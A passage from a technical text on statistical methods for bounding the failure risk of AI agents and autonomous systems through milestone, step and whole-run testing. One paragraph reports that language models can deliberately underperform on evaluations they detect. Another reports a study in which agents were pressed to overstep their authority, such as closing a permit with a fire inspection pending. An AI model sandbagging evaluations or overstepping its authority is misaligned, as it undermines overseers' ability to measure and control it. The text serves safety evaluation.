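These calculations assume that the states in the step tests have the same distribution as the states the system reaches at those steps in use. The surest way to get such a state is to run the system up to that step, but this loses much of the saving expected from testing steps separately. Setting up the states directly takes less work, but they may be easier for the system to handle. For example, a drone that starts each test at rest in the middle of a corridor has no sideways speed, whereas a drone that has flown through 50 steps of wind may be drifting toward a wall.

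*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. To apply the results to real use, they must assume that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those from any state the agent reaches, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it.

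Multiplying the average success rates of individual milestones can give the wrong chance of passing them all, even if each rate is correct. Suppose a hidden factor lets the agent pass every milestone in 10% of attempts at the task and none in the rest. Two milestones tested separately would each have a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

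In this setting, the agent must pass every milestone to cause harm, so a few tests can support a strong claim. For example, an agent might fail all ten tests at each of four milestones. If each failure in use sends it back to the start, then under the paper's assumptions these results show, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results cover only 10 attempts. A limit on the chance of any violation is much harder to establish. If one bad step were enough to cause harm, 40 step tests without a violation would limit the risk of a four-step run only to about 35%.

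### Counting independent samples

Steps within a run share the same weather, map and other fixed unknowns, so their outcomes may not be independent. Ten clean runs of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 clean steps. If an evaluator treated these steps as independent, they would put the average step risk below 0.03%. But if a map error determines the outcome of each whole run, there are only ten independent samples, and the risk could be as high as 26%. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), on language-model agents, therefore resamples complete runs instead of single steps when calculating confidence intervals.

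Complete runs can depend on one another too. An agent that attempts each of 20 tasks 50 times produces 1,000 runs, but they cover only 20 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs is

$$\frac{\text{number of runs}}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

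where $k$ is the number of repeats per task. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 1,000 runs are worth about 64, and a clean record limits the risk to about 4.7% instead of 0.3%. A clean record contains no variation from which to estimate $\rho$, so the evaluator has to take it from other data or assume a value.

Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends drawing tests at random from a probability model of those conditions, and re-weighting existing tests that do not follow the model. Suppose a robot makes 90% of its trips in dry weather, and the evaluator has 500 runs without a failure in dry weather and 500 in rain. If the robot's trips were split evenly between dry weather and rain, these runs would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the risk. For the real mix the bound is 0.54%, because only half the runs were in dry weather,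 when the robot makes most of its trips.

Combining test results from separate scenarios can give a very loose upper bound on the probability of error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combines results in this way for a small racing car whose track is a sequence of segments in an unknown order. For arbitrary tracks, the upper bound is extremely high. The paper suggests that a domain expert might restrict the car to tracks made of straight and right-hand segments.

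Adding runs does not help much if the system recognises the test. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If the model follows one such strategy in every run, the runs are not independent evidence about how it behaves in use.

### Auditing a two-stage pipeline

The benefit of auditing whole runs depends heavily on the size of the audit. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested a two-stage pipeline for detecting network intrusions. The first stage sorts traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and the second identifies which of four variants of the attack it is. Each stage returns a set of possible labels, which conformal prediction calibrates to miss the true label at most 5% of the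 time. A run fails if either set misses the true label, so the union bound (which Li calls the Bonferroni bound) limits the failure rate to 10%.

The experiment used six open language models and two datasets. The errors of the two stages were almost uncorrelated on one dataset, but on the other their correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, depending on the model. Using different models for the two stages barely changed the average correlation, so the correlation probably came from samples that were hard for every model.

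A direct audit counts the runs in which either stage fails and calculates an upper confidence limit on that rate. If the evaluator has only separate certificates for the stages, the alternative is

$$P(E_1 \cup E_2) \le U_1 + U_2 - L_{12},$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are upper limits on the two error rates and $L_{12}$ is a lower limit on the probability that both stages fail. Hunter's bound extends this to more stages.

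| Method | Runs audited (by dataset) | Average limit on the failure rate | Compared with the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | none | 10.0% | – |
| Direct audit, small | 109 or 397 | 12.4% | 24% looser |
| Direct audit, large | 1,376 or 3,500 | 8.6% | 13.7% tighter |
| Separate certificates, large | 1,376 or 3,500 | 9.9% | 0.6% tighter |

The small audit did worse than the union bound because a small sample leaves a wide gap between the measured rate and its upper confidence limit. For example, five failures in 109 runs is a rate of 4.6%, but at the 99% confidence that Li used for each split of the data, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Separate certificates widen this gap further because they combine the uncertainty of three estimates. The lower limit $L_{12}$ also stays at zero until a run fails at both stages. If such runs have probability $q$, it takes about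 $3/q$ runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Across Li's 12 combinations of model and dataset, $3/q$ ranged from 102 to 2,966 runs.

The large direct audit gave a limit below 10% for all six models on the dataset with correlated errors, but for only one of the six on the other dataset. Overlapping errors explain only part of the gain on the first dataset. Its stages also missed the true label less often than allowed, so their measured error rates added up to 6.8% on average instead of 10%. Overlap brought the failure rate down to 4.8%. On the second dataset, the error rates added up to 10.1% and the failure rate was 9.8%, so the union bound was almost exact.

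The union bound's 10% limit, like other conformal guarantees, holds only on average over calibration samples, whereas the audit limits apply to the particular pipelines that Li calibrated and tested. Someone who has to approve one pipeline needs a limit that applies to that pipeline, even when that limit is higher.

Correlated errors lower the failure rate here because a run fails if either stage fails. They would raise it if a run failed only when both stages did, as with a backup system. Li calculates that two stages with 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 would both fail in 1.7% of runs, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

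With three stages, even exact data on every pair of stages can leave the whole-run risk very uncertain. Li constructs two systems in which each stage fails in half of runs and each pair of stages fails together in 27% of runs. The whole-run risk is 73% in one system and 96% in the other. An evaluator who can observe complete runs should therefore count failed runs directly.

The guarantee failed when the dataset changed. Li calibrated the first stage on one dataset and ran it on 2,000 traffic samples from the other, for each model and in both directions. None of the label sets contained the true label. In one direction, two of the models still ranked the true label first for 77% to 78% of the samples, but never with enough confidence to reach the threshold set on the calibration dataset. An operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the true labels, because 96% to 100% of the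 sets were empty.

### Lengthening agent tests from 4 turns to 10

A short test can miss failures that develop slowly. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, using language-model agents with simulated tools. In each scenario, a simulated user presses the agent to overstep its authority, for example by closing a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. A language model judges whether the run was unsafe. The researchers ran 180 scenarios with up to 4 turns and again with up to 10, using five models that newer ones have since replaced.

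The table's last column shows what the 10-turn rate would be if every turn had the same risk, independent of the other turns. For all scenarios together, that rate is $1 - (1 - 0.433)^{10/4} = 75.8\%$.

| Category | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4 turns | Unsafe, 10 turns | Prediction for independent turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 75.8% |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
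| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 91.6% |
| Others | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

The number of unsafe runs rose by 11, but it would have risen by about 58 if the turns had been independent. One likely reason is that the models and scenarios differ greatly in risk. The runs that are still safe after four turns come mostly from cautious models and easier scenarios, so their later turns are less risky than the average early turn. Some runs also end before they reach the turn limit.

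The evidence for the rise is modest. The reported p-value of 0.035 implies that 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe, so some of the difference between the two tests is due to chance. In the long-horizon category, six scenarios became unsafe and none became safe, but the p-value of 0.031 would not pass a standard correction for testing two categories separately. The judge is another source of error, since human annotators agreed with it in only 78% of comparisons in a separate check.

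The results are still a reason not to extrapolate from short tests. Assuming independent turns would have overestimated the 10-turn rate in every category, while using the 4-turn rate as the estimate would have been 17 percentage points too low for long-horizon instability. The evaluator should test agents for ten turns if they will work for that long in use.

### What a report of results should state

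Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that evidence for approving an AI system should name the exact configuration tested and carry an expiry date. The method is untested, but the same discipline suits any system under a risk limit. A report of test results should state:

- the event that counts as a violation, who or what detects it, and whether the check covers the time between steps
- the horizon, with the start and end of a run and its greatest length
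- the number of runs and violations, the confidence level, and whether the evaluator fixed the passing rule in advance
- the dependence assumption, including any tasks, maps or software that the runs share and any bound used to combine step results
- the conditions of use, including how the evaluator chose the test conditions and which changes would require a new test

For the delivery robot, a report might read: "Software version 4.2 made 2,995 trips of at most one hour, which we drew at random from this year's bookings. Contact sensors recorded no contact with a person at any moment from when the robot left the depot until it returned. We fixed the number of trips in advance. If trips are independent and next year's resemble these, the risk of touching anyone is below 0.1% per trip at 95% confidence. A new software version or delivery area requires a new test."
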